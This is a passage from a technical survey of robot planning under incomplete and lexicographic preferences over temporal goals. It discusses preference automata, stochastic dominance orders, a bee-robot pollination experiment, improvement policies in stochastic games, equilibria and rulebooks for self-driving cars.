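| H | hall | kitchen |
| B | bathroom | hall |

K beats H because of the kitchen, H beats B because of the hall, and B beats K because of the bathroom. Under Rahmani and colleagues' rule, all three runs are incomparable. They prove that their relation is always transitive, so it can't produce such a cycle.

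### The preference automaton

As before, an automaton tracks each temporal goal. Its accepting states are those in which the goal holds if the run ends there. A preference automaton combines the automata of all the goals. Its state is a list q = (q₁, …, qₙ) with one entry per goal, and each step of the run updates every entry:

δ(q, σ) = (δ₁(q₁, σ), …, δₙ(qₙ, σ)),

where σ records what happened in that step and δᵢ is the transition rule of goal i's automaton.

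An ordinary automaton uses accepting states to separate runs that satisfy a goal from those that don't. The preference automaton instead has a preference graph, which groups together all states with the same most preferred goals and has arrows from worse groups to better ones. To compare two runs, one looks up the groups in which they end. If one or more arrows lead from one group to a second, the run in the second group is better. If no path of arrows connects the groups, the runs are incomparable.

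In the parcel example, the automaton for each parcel's delivery goal has two states, "not delivered" and "delivered". Their combination has four states, one for each outcome: a (both arrive), b (clinic only), c (school only) and d (neither). Adding the goal "both parcels arrive" creates no further states, because the other two automata already determine whether it holds.

The four automata in the garden example have six reachable combinations of states. Goals p₁, p₂ and p₃ each correspond to one combination. Goal p₄ corresponds to three, because the robot may have pollinated nothing, only daisies or only orchids, and it needs to remember which. A run that pollinates tulips and then daisies ends in the combination for p₁, while a run that pollinates orchids and then daisies ends in the one for p₂. The tulip run is better because p₁ is preferred to p₂.

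Rahmani and colleagues prove that the automaton compares any two runs exactly as their definition does, so it repeats the mistake about the two parcels unless the customer has added the third goal.

The method also requires every run to satisfy at least one goal. If some runs satisfy none, the designer adds "none of the above" as a goal. If the designer leaves this goal unranked, a run that satisfies none of the original goals is incomparable with every other run, so a policy that keeps a robot on its charger forever is nondominated.

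Many customers would struggle to write such formulas. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) infers the automaton from comparisons between runs and allows "incomparable" as an answer. Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of answers is NP-complete, but if the answers reveal every state and every relation in the ranking, the paper's algorithm recovers the correct automaton in polynomial time. With 400 random runs from Bob's garden, each compared with half of the others, the algorithm succeeded in all ten trials.

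### Three ways to rank policies

A ranking of runs is enough for a robot whose actions always have the same effect, because each deterministic policy produces a single run. In the garden, every policy produces a probability distribution over runs because of the bird and the weather. Suppose one policy achieves p₂ for certain and another achieves p₁ with probability 0.24 and p₃ otherwise. Bob prefers p₁ to p₂ but has no view on how p₂ compares with p₃, so his ranking of runs doesn't determine which policy is better.

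A stochastic order turns the ranking of outcomes into a ranking of distributions. Rahmani and colleagues take three such orders from a 1987 paper by William Massey on Markov processes. Each order uses a family of sets of outcomes. A distribution P dominates Q if P gives every set in the family at least as much probability as Q does, and at least one set more.

Every set in the family is increasing, meaning that if it contains an outcome x, it also contains every outcome at least as good as x. More probability on such a set is therefore always better. The three orders differ in which increasing sets they include. The table leaves out the empty set and the set of all outcomes because their probabilities are always 0 and 1.

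| Order | Sets in the family | For the four parcel outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | every increasing set | {a}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c} |
| Weak | for each x, everything at least as good as x | {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} |
| Weak* | for each x, everything except x and what is worse than x | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c} |

If the ranking of outcomes is complete, the three orders agree. With incomparable outcomes, they can contradict each other, as an example from Rahmani and colleagues shows. Its four outcomes have the same ranking as the parcels, so a can again stand for "both arrive" and d for "neither arrives". There are three distributions:

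| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| P₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| P₃ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding up the entries gives the probability of each increasing set:

| | {a} | {a, b} | {a, c} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| P₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| P₃ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

P₁ has the highest probability in every column, so it dominates the other two under all three orders. P₂ and P₃ tie on {a, b} and {a, c}. The weak order also includes {a}, where P₃ is ahead, so P₃ dominates P₂. The weak* order includes {a, b, c} in place of {a}, and there P₂ is ahead, so P₂ dominates P₃. The strong order includes both sets and leaves the two distributions unranked. (The paper prints 1 for P₂'s probability of {a, b, c} in the strong comparison. The correct value is 0.8, because P₂ delivers nothing with probability 0.2, but the correction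 doesn't change the verdict.)

### What the weak orders assume

The strong order is ordinary stochastic dominance. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) proves that one distribution assigns at least as much probability as another to every increasing set if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the ranking. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes such an improvement as making everyone with such a utility function better off.

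In *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien use a result of Strassen to derive another equivalent condition that is easier to picture. P dominates Q if one can turn Q into P by moving probability only from worse outcomes to better ones. For example, one can turn P₂ into P₁ by moving all 0.3 from c and 0.2 from b to a, and then the 0.2 on d to c. No such moves turn P₂ into P₃ or P₃ into P₂.

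The weak and weak* orders go further than the ranking of outcomes. To see what they add, give the weak order's sets {a}, {a, b} and {a, c} the non-negative weights v₁, v₂ and v₃, and add up a distribution's weighted probabilities. The total is its expected utility for the function

u(a) = v₁ + v₂ + v₃, u(b) = v₂, u(c) = v₃, u(d) = 0.

With any such weights, the two parcels together are worth at least as much as the sum of their separate values. The weak order compares distributions only for customers who value the parcels this way, as they would if the parcels were two halves of one piece of equipment.

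For the weak* order, the weights belong to {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}, and the utilities are

u(a) = v₁ + v₂ + v₃, u(b) = v₁ + v₃, u(c) = v₂ + v₃, u(d) = 0.

Now the two parcels together are worth at most the sum of their separate values. This would make sense if the clinic and the school could share the medicine, so that the first delivery mattered most.

In the parcel example, a fair coin toss between "both" and "neither" dominates a fair toss between "clinic only" and "school only" under the weak order, but the weak* order reverses this. A designer who used the weak order to discard dominated policies could therefore discard the best policy for a customer who wants at least one building to receive medicine.

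If a customer has ranked only the outcomes, we don't know whether the parcels complement or replace each other. The strong order is then the safe choice, because any policy it discards is also dominated under the other two orders. It therefore leaves the largest set of nondominated policies. Rahmani and colleagues call it conservative for that reason and present the weaker orders as alternatives that make more policies comparable.

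The strong order can also require far more sets. If m mutually incomparable goals lie between a best and a worst one, the weak and weak* orders each have m + 1 sets, and the strong order has 2ᵐ. For Bob's two middle goals, that is three sets versus four, and for ten it would be 11 versus 1,024.

### One objective for each set

Once the designer chooses an order, planning reduces to solving a multi-objective MDP. As with a single temporal goal, the algorithm pairs each state of the original MDP with each state of the automaton. Every policy must end its run with probability one, and the automaton's state at that point shows which group the run belongs to.

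Each set in the chosen order becomes one objective, which is to maximise the probability of ending in that set. For Bob, the sets are:

| Order | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Weak | {p₁}, {p₁, p₂}, {p₁, p₃} |
| Strong | {p₁}, {p₁, p₂}, {p₁, p₃}, {p₁, p₂, p₃} |
| Weak* | {p₁, p₂}, {p₁, p₃}, {p₁, p₂, p₃} |

Rahmani and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is nondominated under the chosen order. Their proof uses a correspondence between the two models, in which a policy that depends only on the pair (s, q) becomes a policy in the original MDP with the automaton state as its memory. Both versions have the same probability of ending in each set, so a policy that dominated one would also dominate the other. Their theorem covers only this direction, but the converse follows from the same equality of probabilities.

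The objectives resemble the multi-utility representation of an incomplete preference. In the parcel example, {a, b} corresponds to the clinic's utility function, which is 1 on a and b and 0 elsewhere, and {a, c} corresponds to the school's, which is 1 on a and c and 0 elsewhere. The weak and weak* orders each add one more function, and the strong order adds both.

The designer can now use any solver for multi-objective MDPs. Computing the whole Pareto front is usually infeasible, so Rahmani and colleagues use weighted sums. They set the value of each final state to the total weight of the sets that contain it, then run ordinary value iteration. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that such multi-objective problems become computationally hard when the robot faces an opponent.

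### What the bee robot does

The garden's MDP has 10,460 states. Pairing them with the automaton's states gives 36,649 reachable states and 946,467 transitions. Building both models took about five seconds. For each stochastic order, Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 weight vectors at random and computed a policy for each vector. No policy in a sample dominated another, as their theorem implies.

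For the weak order, the formula for the parcels shows what a weight vector means. If the three weights sum to one, they define a utility function in which p₁ is worth 1, p₄ is worth 0, and the values of p₂ and p₃ are the weights on {p₁, p₂} and {p₁, p₃}. Here are five of the ten published policies for the weak order, with the weights expressed as values and the probability of each goal:

| Value of p₂ | Value of p₃ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
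|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.068 | **0.806** | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 0.519 | 0.347 | 0.173 | 0.465 | 0.354 | 0.008 |
| 0.208 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |
| 0.395 | 0.392 | 0.240 | 0.067 | 0.685 | 0.008 |
| 0.223 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | **0.741** | 0.009 |

All five policies are nondominated, but their outcomes in the garden differ widely. One achieves p₂ with probability 0.806, and another achieves p₃ with probability 0.741. The full range is wider, since an earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022), lists a nondominated policy for the same garden that achieves p₂ with probability 1.00 to two decimal places.

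The probability of p₁ never exceeds about 0.24, whatever the weights. Pollinating tulips and then another type takes at least 12 steps, and the battery lasts only 12, so any delay from the bird or the rain makes the task impossible. Among policies that reach this maximum, the probability of p₃ still ranges from roughly 0.55 to 0.74.

A high value for a goal does not always lead to a high probability of achieving it. With p₂ worth 0.208 and p₃ only 0.050, the robot still ends with p₃ more than half the time. This is because a robot trying for p₁ has to pollinate the tulips first, which are seven steps from the start, and if it then runs out of time, it has already achieved p₃. The robot therefore tries for p₂ only when p₂ is valuable enough to justify giving up both the chance of p₁ and the good fallback of p₃. Rahmani and colleagues instead explain the frequency of p₃ by saying that satisfying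 p₁ implies p₃, but that isn't true of their formulas, since p₃ allows only tulips.

One can work out how valuable. Comparing the policy with p₂ at 0.806 and the policy with p₃ at 0.741, the p₂ policy has the higher expected utility when

value of p₂ > 0.215 + 0.782 × value of p₃.

If p₃ is worth 0.3, for example, p₂ has to be worth more than about 0.45. Bob's ranking only places both values between 0 and 1, so it is consistent with either policy. In the experiment, a random number generator selected the policy.

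Equal weights treat p₂ and p₃ as equally good, but Bob said that they were incomparable, which the small-improvement test shows is a different claim. They also fix how good the two goals are relative to p₁, and that value depends on the stochastic order. The sets that contain p₂ have one third of the total weight under the weak order, half under the strong order and two thirds under the weak* order, and the same holds for p₃.

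The effect appears when the robot moves less reliably. In a second version of the garden, the robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.7. The table compares the policies for equal weights.

| Motion | Order | Value of p₂ and p₃ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | all three | 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 | 0.241 | 0.053 | **0.699** | 0.007 |
| Noisy | weak | 1/3 | 0.008 | **0.821** | 0.120 | 0.051 |
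| Noisy | strong | 1/2 | 0.002 | **0.931** | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Noisy | weak* | 2/3 | 0.000 | **0.953** | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The robot heads for the tulips and usually achieves p₃ when its motion is exact, but with noisy motion it skips the tulips and usually achieves p₂. Noise wastes steps, and p₁ can be achieved only if no steps are wasted, so the fallback that made the tulips attractive no longer leads to anything better. Equal weights make p₂ and p₃ worth the same, so the robot pursues whichever is more likely to succeed.

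Rahmani and colleagues describe the noisy policies as more conservative. The implied utilities explain the small differences between the three orders more simply. As the value of p₂ rises from one third to two thirds of the value of p₁, gambling on p₁ makes less sense, and the probability of p₁ falls from 0.008 to zero.

The switch would be harmless if Bob were indifferent between p₂ and p₃, but he isn't, and he may mind that slippery motors have changed which flowers get pollinated. Showing him the probabilities would at least let him decide. He may have no opinion about whether p₂ is worth 0.45, but he might well be able to choose between an 81% chance of p₂ and a 74% chance of p₃ plus a better chance of p₁.

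## Guarantees of certain or possible improvement, alone and against an opponent

The bee robot's policy changed when its motors became less reliable, so an engineer who misjudges a probability can end up with a policy that pollinates the wrong flowers. Some guarantees don't need exact probabilities. A policy reaches a goal almost surely if it does so with probability one, and positively if the probability is above zero. In a finite MDP, whether either kind of policy exists depends only on which states each action can lead to.

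Suppose the delivery robot has to cross an icy junction and any attempt may fail. If it can retry without limit, it crosses almost surely (with probability 1), whether one attempt in ten fails or 99 in a hundred. If its battery lasts for only five attempts, it crosses only positively (with a probability above 0 but below 1).

### Improving on what is already certain

A robot that pursues the best goal it can achieve almost surely can be too cautious, as Kulkarni and Fu (2022) show in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives*. In their example, one action is certain to achieve a goal F₁. Another is certain to achieve either F₂ or F₃, both better than F₁, but chance decides which. Neither F₂ nor F₃ is certain by itself, so the robot settles for F₁.

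The delivery robot can face the same problem. Suppose it stands at a crossing with one parcel and can't come back to try again. The customer would rather have the parcel delivered to either the clinic or the school than returned to the depot, and would rather have it returned than lost, but can't rank the clinic against the school.

| Road | Where it may lead | Best goal the robot can then be sure of |
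|---|---|---|
| Main road | the depot | depot |
| Ferry | the clinic's bank or the school's bank | clinic or school |
| Bridge | the clinic, or a closed gate with just enough battery left to reach the depot | clinic or depot |
| Mud track | the clinic, or a ditch | clinic or nothing |

At the crossing, the depot is the best goal the robot can be sure of achieving. For any state s, let MP(s) be the set of most preferred goals among those the robot can achieve almost surely from s. A move from s to s′ is an improvement if some goal in MP(s′) is better than some goal in MP(s), and a weakening if some goal in MP(s) is better than some goal in MP(s′).

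Kulkarni and Fu define two kinds of policy, both of which must avoid every weakening. A safe and almost-surely improving policy makes an improvement with probability one, and a safe and positively improving policy makes one with positive probability. At the crossing, only the ferry is almost-surely improving. The bridge is positively improving, because the robot can still reach the depot if the gate is closed. The mud track is unsafe.

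The mud track is unsafe only if "nothing" counts as a goal ranked below all the others. Otherwise MP is empty in the ditch, so there is no pair of goals to compare and losing the parcel doesn't count as a weakening. Kulkarni and Fu rank "no item" below every item in their experiment.

To compute these policies, they build an improvement MDP with two copies of every state, (s, 0) and (s, 1). It leaves out moves that weaken. Moves that improve lead to a copy marked 1, and the remaining moves lead to a copy marked 0. The robot's only goal is then to reach any state marked 1.

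For the positive version, the algorithm works backwards from the marked states and adds every state with an action that might lead to one already found. For the almost-sure version, it repeatedly deletes states that can't reach a marked state, along with any action that might lead to a deleted state. Improvement is certain from the states that remain. Both computations take polynomial time.

The first of the construction's two flaws is that it deletes only the bad branch of an action. On the mud track, this removes the ditch outcome and leaves only the clinic, so the most dangerous road looks like a certain improvement. An earlier version of Kulkarni and Fu's work avoids this by disabling the whole action if any of its branches is a weakening.

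The other flaw affects both versions, because they check for weakening one step at a time. Suppose the customer hasn't ranked delivery to the library against anything else. A robot that is sure of the clinic may move to a place where it is sure only of the library, and from there to a place where it is sure only of the depot. Neither step is a weakening, but together they are a decline from the clinic to the depot. This can't happen with a complete preference, because steps that are each no worse then lead to a result that is no worse overall. The later paper's definition of safety rules out the decline because it compares every later point with the start. A designer can enforce that definition by marking every state that is a weakening of the starting state and requiring the policy to avoid those states.

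After one improvement, the robot can look for another. Kulkarni and Fu compute levels of states to count how many improvements the robot can guarantee. Level one contains the states from which it can guarantee an improvement. Level two contains the states from which it can guarantee an improvement that leaves it in level one, and so on. When no further improvement is available, the robot pursues one of the best goals it can be sure of reaching.

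The test case is a robot that collects items on a 5 × 5 grid with slippery cells, modelled as an MDP with 3,600 states. Better items become available only after a first pickup. From the centre, the robot can't be certain of getting any particular item. Going north guarantees that it gets one of two items and a better one later, which makes two improvements. Going south may also lead to two improvements, but the robot could get stuck in a slippery cell until its battery runs out. The almost-surely improving policy therefore only goes north, while the positively improving one allows both directions. The robot could be certain of at least one improvement from 768 states and of two from 98. It had a chance of at least one from 926 states and of two from 167.

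The method counts the bridge as an opportunity whenever the gate has a positive probability of being open, so it treats a gate that opens one day a year the same as one that is nearly always open. The customer still has the depot if the attempt fails, but trying the bridge uses time and battery, which the ranking of goals leaves out.

### An opponent with the opposite preferences

Besides chance, a robot may face an opponent, such as another driver, who tries to stop it from achieving its goals. Kulkarni and colleagues model this as a stochastic game in which two players choose actions at the same time and chance then selects the next state. A preference automaton tracks the temporal goals. The opponent's preferences are the exact reverse of the robot's, and outcomes that the robot's preferences leave unranked are also unranked for the opponent. Here, a policy is almost-sure winning for a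 goal if it achieves the goal with probability one against every policy of the opponent.

The algorithm gives every outcome a single number, its rank, because using several utility functions would require solving a multi-objective stochastic game. Outcomes to which nothing is preferred have rank 0. The algorithm removes these, gives rank 1 to the outcomes that are now at the top, and continues until none are left. For the clinic and school parcels, "both arrive" has rank 0, "clinic only" and "school only" have rank 1, and "neither" has rank 2. A better outcome always has a lower rank, but two outcomes with different ranks may be incomparable.

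The algorithm then checks, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether the player can almost surely reach an outcome of rank k or lower, whatever the opponent does. It returns a policy for the first k that works. The running time grows quadratically with the size of the game and linearly with the number of ranks.

In a small game, the opponent has one barrier. If the robot drives to the clinic first, the opponent can close the road to the school, and if it drives to the school first, the opponent can close the road to the clinic. The robot can guarantee "clinic only" or "school only", which both have rank 1, but it can't guarantee that both parcels arrive. With a complete preference, all policies with the best worst case would have equally good worst cases, so the robot could use any of them. Here the worst cases are incomparable, so the customer's preference doesn't support the algorithm's choice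 of one policy over the other.

Ranks can also hide such a choice, because they give priority to outcomes the customer hasn't compared with any other. Suppose the robot could return both parcels to the sender, and the customer hasn't ranked this against anything. No outcome is preferred to it, so it has rank 0. The algorithm therefore stops at k = 0, and the robot sends the parcels back without considering a delivery. The customer's ranking permits this, but it also permits delivering one parcel.

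The formal guarantee is called nondominated almost-sure winning. It is based on comparing two policies' least preferred possible outcomes against the same opponent policy. One policy dominates the other if at least one of its worst outcomes is better than one of the other's, and none is worse. A policy has the guarantee if no alternative dominates it, whatever policy the opponent uses.

This definition is too strong. Suppose two bridges lead to the clinic, the opponent blocks one of them, and the robot has to choose before it knows which. If it chooses the blocked bridge, it can get only as far as the depot. Whichever bridge the opponent blocks, taking the other one dominates every other policy. Tossing a coin is dominated in both cases, because it might lead to the depot. No policy therefore satisfies the definition, although Kulkarni and colleagues state that one always exists. Their algorithm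 instead finds a policy with the best rank that the player can guarantee against every opponent, which in this game means reaching the depot.

An example from Kulkarni and colleagues has two drones on a 5 × 5 grid. Drone A has ten rounds to deliver packages, and drone B tries to stop it. A prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and also prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to delivering only one of them. Package 1 and the pair are incomparable. The task is to choose A's starting cell. If A starts in any of three cells, B can prevent every delivery. Kulkarni and colleagues report that if A starts in a cell where B can't stop it from picking up a package, A can guarantee rank 0, which means delivering either package 1 or the pair.

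That result is hard to reconcile with the drones' movement, since each move goes astray with probability 0.2. A then has a small but positive chance of drifting until the ten rounds are over, so A shouldn't be able to make a delivery with probability one. An earlier paper by the same authors, on games without chance, lists the same three cells, but as starting cells from which B can stop every delivery.

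### Equilibria

That earlier paper, *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024), also covers players whose interests partly or fully agree. The players take turns, and every move has a deterministic effect. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can get a strictly preferred outcome by changing only their own policy. An incomparable outcome gives a player no reason to deviate, so incomplete preferences can create additional equilibria.

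When preferences are opposite, the paper's theorem says that two policies form an equilibrium exactly when each has the best worst-case rank. The proof assumes that the two players' ranks for an outcome always add up to the same number. This holds for the four parcel outcomes, but it can fail when one chain of preferences is longer than another. Suppose the robot wants a clinic parcel to arrive early rather than late, and a school parcel to arrive early rather than late and late rather than never. It can't rank clinic outcomes against school outcomes. The opponent chooses which parcel the robot carries:

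| Parcel | The robot's options | Rank for the robot | Rank for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | early | 0 | 1 |
| Clinic | late | 1 | 0 |
| School | late | 1 | 1 |
| School | never | 2 | 0 |

The opponent could also allow an early school delivery, which has rank 0 for the robot and 2 for the opponent. The robot can't guarantee better than rank 1, because the opponent may choose the school. A policy of delivering either parcel late therefore has the best worst-case rank. The opponent can't guarantee better than rank 1 either, and choosing the clinic achieves this. If the players use these two policies, the clinic parcel arrives late, which is not an equilibrium because the robot could have delivered it early.

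When preferences partly agree, the result depends on whether a player helps the other when doing so doesn't worsen its own outcome. In one of the paper's examples, drone A can deliver its favourite package alone, but drone B can't deliver anything within ten steps. If A is willing to help, B hands it a second package, and A delivers that one after its own. A still gets its best outcome, and B does better than it could alone.

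For players with identical preferences, Kulkarni and colleagues state that a pair of policies is an equilibrium exactly when it leads to one of the best reachable outcomes. Pairs that lead to such an outcome are equilibria, but other pairs can be too. Suppose one drone can deliver a single parcel itself or hand two parcels to a second drone, which can deliver both or neither. If the second drone's policy is to deliver neither, the first does best to deliver one parcel itself. The second then never receives any parcels, so changing its policy makes no difference. Neither drone can gain by changing only its own policy, although both would prefer that both parcels arrive.

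A subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out. It requires the policies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the players would avoid. If the second drone received the parcels, it would do better to deliver them, so refusing is not part of any such equilibrium.

*Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) determines how hard it is to decide whether a game has a subgame perfect equilibrium that gives each player a specified payoff or one they prefer to it. Each player has a finite list of payoffs, and an automaton recognises the infinite runs that yield each payoff. A player's preference can be any relation between payoffs, including an incomplete or circular one.

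An equilibrium with the required payoffs exists exactly when a Prover can win a new game against a Challenger. The Prover announces a payoff for each player and then plays out the supposed equilibrium one move at a time. The Challenger either accepts a move or makes the player whose turn it is deviate. After a deviation, the Prover announces new payoffs, and the deviating player must not prefer their new payoff to any that the Prover has announced for them since their current series of deviations began. If the deviations eventually stop, the Prover wins if the last announcement is correct. If only one player keeps deviating forever, the Prover wins if that player never gains by it. If two or more players keep deviating forever, the Prover wins.

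Bruyère and colleagues prove that solving this game is EXPTIME-complete, so it can be done in exponential time but not in polynomial time. In their proof, two players simulate a computation with limited memory. One player declares the machine's state at each step, and either can accuse the other of an error. A false accusation is penalized as heavily as missing a real error, so only a correct simulation is compatible with equilibrium. The problem remains EXPTIME-complete with only two players, and also when each player has only three payoffs. Finding a Nash equilibrium with given payoffs is EXPTIME-complete too, but if the number of payoffs is fixed, it is PSPACE-complete, which is generally thought to be easier.

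Nash equilibria always exist in these games if every player's preference is a strict partial order, but subgame perfect equilibria may not exist even if all preferences are complete. Suppose two drones can pass a parcel back and forth forever. The first drone would most like the second to deliver it, would next prefer to deliver it itself, and likes endless passing least. The second likes endless passing best, then delivering the parcel itself, then delivery by the first. If the first always delivers when it has the parcel, the second prefers to deliver it rather than give it back, so the first would do better to pass it. If the first always passes, so does the second, and the first would then do better to deliver.

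A single player with circular preferences may have no Nash equilibrium, because every choice can have a preferred alternative. The rule in Kulkarni and Fu's earlier paper can rank runs in a circle, so this problem may arise under it.

### Meeting as many goals as possible

A customer often wants the robot to achieve several goals, but the environment can prevent it from achieving them all. In *Multi-Property Synthesis*, Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) compute every set of goals that a controller can guarantee together. They assign no probabilities to the environment's behavior and allow for the worst case. At the icy junction, every attempt to cross could then fail, so crossing would not be guaranteed.

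The method builds one automaton that tracks all the goals and works with pairs (s, C), where s is a state and C is a set of goals. It starts with the pairs in which every goal in C already holds at s. It adds a pair (s, C) if the controller has a move at s after which, whatever the environment does, the next state is already paired with C. A controller that can guarantee a set of goals can also guarantee any subset of it, so the method needs to keep only the largest sets.

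Here one result is better than another if it includes the same goals and at least one more. This ranking, called set inclusion, is also a partial order. In one of Weinhuber and colleagues' examples, a controller can guarantee goals 1 and 2 or goals 2 and 3, but not all three. Neither set contains the other, so the method leaves them unranked and returns a policy for one of them. With ten goals, up to 252 sets can be unranked against each other.

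Inclusion assumes that meeting another goal never does harm, which is false if the goals are to give a patient each of two medicines that shouldn't be taken together. It also ignores how important each goal is. If a controller can guarantee delivery to the clinic or to the depot but not both, inclusion doesn't rank the two, even if the customer clearly prefers the clinic.

On every reported problem, the program was faster than checking each set of goals separately. The speed-ups of around a hundredfold came from tiny problems on which checking each set separately took at most 0.02 seconds. On problems with more than a thousand states, the program was 1.6 to 13 times faster. A problem with 17 goals and about 100 million states took 17 minutes instead of 47.

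The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the goals' formulas, which Weinhuber and colleagues use as the measure of input size. Translating a formula into an automaton can already cause a doubly exponential increase in size. The quadratic time for stochastic games is not directly comparable, because it is measured from the size of a game that already includes the automaton.

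Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, instead give each goal a numerical value and add up the values of the goals achieved, so any two results can be compared. They define three ways to maximise the total. Max-guarantee synthesis picks a fixed set of goals in advance and guarantees all of them. Max-observation synthesis guarantees a total value but lets the set of goals achieved differ from run to run. The incremental version also raises the guarantee during a run whenever the environment allows it.

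In their example, a robot should visit five rooms of equal value. One path leads to room 1. On the other, a switch controlled by the environment sends the robot either to rooms 2 and 3 or to rooms 4 and 5. Max-guarantee synthesis chooses room 1, since no other room is certain. Inclusion gives the same answer, because it too compares only sets fixed in advance. Max-observation synthesis chooses the path with the switch, which is certain to lead to two rooms. The delivery robot has the same kind of certainty with the ferry, but there the customer only had to prefer both possible destinations to the depot, without giving any of them a value.

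To illustrate the incremental version, Cao and colleagues add a route from room 2 to rooms 4 and 5, through a door that the environment controls. A robot in room 2 that can use this route should take it instead of going on to room 3, because it will then visit three rooms in total instead of two. The algorithm for stochastic games could use a similar refinement, because it may return a policy that goes to the depot even after an opponent has carelessly left the way to the clinic open.

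Each of the three kinds of synthesis solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of the 1,145 benchmark problems within five minutes per problem. Max-observation synthesis guaranteed a higher total than max-guarantee synthesis on only 16 of them, so committing to a fixed set of goals rarely lowered the guaranteed total on these benchmarks.

Adding up values is convenient, but it treats equal totals as equally good, so it can't represent a customer who finds delivery to the clinic and delivery to the school incomparable.

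## Priorities that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh

A controller that adds up values will always give up a large good for enough small ones. If avoiding a collision is worth 1,000 and each minute saved is worth 1, a delivery robot will accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision to save two minutes. Some customers reject every such trade-off. They want the lowest possible risk, and they care about time only when choosing among routes that share that risk.

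A lexicographic preference puts the objectives in order of priority and compares two options on the first objective where they differ. It is named after the way a dictionary orders words. If risk takes priority over time, the four routes rank C, B, D, A. A fifth route with a risk of 1 and a time of 8 would beat C, because the two tie on risk and the fifth is faster.

### Complete but not continuous

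A lexicographic preference is complete because it ranks every pair of options. Two options are ranked by the most important objective on which they differ, and they are equally good if they agree on every objective. However, the preference violates the continuity axiom.

Suppose outcome x is a ten-minute trip without a collision, y is a twenty-minute trip without a collision, and z is a collision. The customer prefers x to y and y to z. Continuity requires that the customer also prefer a mixture of x and z to y if the mixture's chance ε of z is small enough. But only the mixture risks a collision, so the customer prefers y however small a positive ε is. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because if u(x) > u(y), then (1 − ε)u(x) + εu(z) also exceeds u(y) once ε is small enough.

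Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because they lack a property of ordinary numbers: enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number. The customer with one parcel for the clinic and one for the school has the opposite kind of preference, which is continuous but incomplete. Representing either customer's preference takes several utility functions. The lexicographic customer checks them in order and decides at the first difference, while the other customer prefers an option only if all the functions agree.

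### One level at a time

To compute a policy, the designer minimises the top objective, adds a constraint that holds that objective at its optimum, then minimises the second, and repeats this for each lower objective. In the linear program for MDPs, each level requires one extra constraint and one more run of the solver, which is far less work than tracing a Pareto front. With value iteration, the designer deletes every action that doesn't attain the minimum for the first objective and solves the second problem with the remaining actions.

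Deleting suboptimal actions isn't enough when the top objective is the probability of reaching a goal. Suppose the robot's best chance of reaching the clinic from a crossing is 0.8. Driving round the block and back to the crossing leaves that chance at 0.8, so the action isn't deleted, but a robot that circles forever never arrives. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) describes a similar problem in games, where a player who commits to an individually optimal action can fail to achieve the optimal value.

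*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) looks for the shortest expected path among the policies that maximise the probability of reaching the target. The average covers only the runs that arrive, since the others would have infinite length. Suppose a robot can reach a clinic by either of two roads with probability 0.8, in six or four steps, or by a track with probability 0.79, in one step. It takes the four-step road, because the track's probability of arrival is one percentage point lower.

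### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A strict order of priority is hard to specify. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible format developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A rule gives each trajectory a violation score of zero or more. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit, and for harm to people it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No trajectory counts as infeasible, because a car with no good options still has to pick the least bad one.

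A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order of priority, which allows rules to share a rank and allows pairs of rules to have no ranking. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

A trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, x does better on some more important rule. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is transitive and that two trajectories are equally good only if they have the same score on every rule. If the rules form a single chain, from most to least important, the relation is the lexicographic order.

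In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle in its lane. Three rules matter at first: don't get blocked, stay in the lane, and keep clear of the obstacle. Not getting blocked has the highest priority, and the other two rules are not ranked against each other.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: drive up to the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
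| c: cross the line and pass with room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d: the same, by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

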